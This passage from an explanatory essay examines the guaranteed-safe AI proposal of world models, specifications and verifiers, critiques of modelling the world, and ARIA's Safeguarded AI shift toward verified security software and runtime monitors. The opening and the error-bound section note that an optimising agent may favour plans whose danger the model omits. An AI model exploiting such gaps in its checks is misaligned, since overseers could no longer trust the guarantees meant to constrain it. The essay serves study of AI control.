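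Dalrymple and colleagues try to reduce this pressure by requiring a specification that an agent can satisfy completely. Once the cart is certain to stay out of cell 10, the agent gains nothing by looking for a safer route. But if the agent also maximises speed among the plans that meet the specification, it still has a reason to favour plans whose danger the model leaves out.

### The guaranteed-safe AI proposal

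Dalrymple and colleagues want to bring the outside world into the proof. A guaranteed-safe AI system, in their definition, has three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
- a *safety specification*, which describes which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which produces a guarantee, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

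For the cart, the world model would include the wheels and how often they slip, and the specification would refer to the cart's real position. The guarantee could be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of entering the drop, or, if neither is available, an estimate of that limit that becomes accurate with enough computing time. Nobody has to understand how the AI system works inside, as long as the verifier can check what it does.

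The quality of the guarantee depends on the quality of the world model, which Dalrymple and colleagues rank from 0 to 5. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model, perhaps after a machine wrote it, and at level 4 somebody has proved that it agrees with the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world, but a specification that general may be too weak to be useful. The cart's theorem about its stored position comes close to level 5, since it doesn't mention the wheels or the floor, and it didn't keep the cart out of the drop.

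Specifications have their own scale, from 0 to 7. The middle levels include handwritten rules for limited properties, such as a robot not colliding with anything, and logical formulas in which a neural network determines what counts as, say, a person. Level 7 would encode everything that humans might want in every context. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that proving an AI respects human values may be impossible but is worth attempting. This is easiest to accept if the attempt doesn't have to reach level 7, since a proof that a robot never hits anyone is valuable even without a complete specification of human values.

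Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, had made a stronger claim in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They argued that the only way to control an AGI is to run it on hardware that accepts only code with a proof of the required properties. A machine that makes DNA would similarly reject any order without a proof that the result is harmless. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposed making AGI without quantitative safety bounds illegal, just as the law forbids selling a drug without them.

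### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics object that existing proofs about physical machines fall far short of guaranteeing safe behavior. Engineers used a formal tool to check the design of the navigation computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool searched every state of the design for errors, but this didn't prove that the rover would land safely, or even that no transistor would fail on the way. Despite enormous investment, no self-driving car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

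Tegmark and Omohundro's DNA machine would need a detailed simulation of the human body, not just a model of a computer, to predict exactly what a new virus does to people. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one exceptionally simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, nearly all of them more complicated. Simulating the body would also require accurate starting data, and a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, took up 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that nobody can work out from physics alone whether a molecule is poisonous, because the answer depends on facts about human cells that researchers have to measure.

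The best reply is that a safety proof only needs limits on what might happen, so it doesn't have to predict what will. The cart's proof doesn't predict the sensor's readings because it holds for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way. The world model lists everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and the verifier checks every action. A DNA machine could avoid the need to simulate bodies by making only sequences from an approved list, but then it couldn't make any new ones.

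A model that places few limits on the environment is easier to build, but it makes the guarantee harder to achieve or less useful. If the model allows a pedestrian to jump in front of a robot at any moment, no moving robot can be guaranteed to avoid a collision. The designers then have to assume limits on what the pedestrian will do, which may be false, or settle for a weaker guarantee, such as that the robot always brakes as soon as it detects someone.

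Another reply is that the model can include its own uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case. If a plan is safe according to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, then the plan is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at one in 10,000, this gives at least 90% over 1,000 steps but less than 1% over 50,000. Somebody also has to justify the value of ε. Testing the model on ordinary situations doesn't do that, because an optimising agent may seek out situations where the model is wrong. The limit on errors has to hold for the plans the agent chooses.

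Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system could seriously endanger humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, so accurate models of the world must be possible. This is less convincing than it first appears, because somebody who wants to cause an epidemic needs only one method that works and can learn from failed attempts, while the verifier has to exclude every method in advance. The AI system's own model might also be a network that no human can inspect, which would be only level 1 on their scale.

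Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That's true, and it's an advantage over tests whose assumptions nobody has written down. But some approaches need far fewer beliefs than others. For example, a limit on the payments an agent can make requires the designers to trust the payment system, while a proof that the agent's advice never harms anyone requires a theory of how its listeners will respond.

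This evidence fits fairly well with Zac Hatfield-Dodds's position in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He likes formal verification and wants it among the methods people try, but thinks many papers substantially overclaim.

### From power grids to firewalls

Dalrymple got the chance to test the proposal as the first director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to use advanced AI under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. Success was supposed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's outputs against a specification.

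In November 2025 the programme gave up a plan to spend £18 million on a dedicated machine-learning team. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned funding round for AI that controls physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. One reason, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, is that developers had released high-risk AI openly, which the programme had hoped they might not do. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that early international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

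The change doesn't prove the critics right, because none of these reasons is that the world turned out to be too hard to model. But the programme no longer tests the hardest part of the proposal early. A firewall, which Dalrymple suggested as a first demonstration, deals mainly with other software, and engineers can describe software far more accurately than patients or pedestrians. Ammann also points to a precedent in HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by hired experts on real systems such as a manned helicopter.

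ARIA invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs under clearly stated assumptions, according to its current *Safeguarded AI* web page. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group then attacks each verified system. This follows the main lesson of Fonseca and colleagues, whose tests of the boundary between verified and unverified code could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs they found. Successful attacks will most likely exploit a false assumption.

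The programme, due to end in late 2027, also aims to produce better tools for the people who review those assumptions. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, the need for trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Her plan includes monitors that compare a running system's observations with its model's predictions. Such a monitor could detect the cart's slipped wheel, because the stored position would reach 0 before the cart touched the wall. But it could detect the slip only when the cart drove back to the wall, and the cart might reach the drop first.
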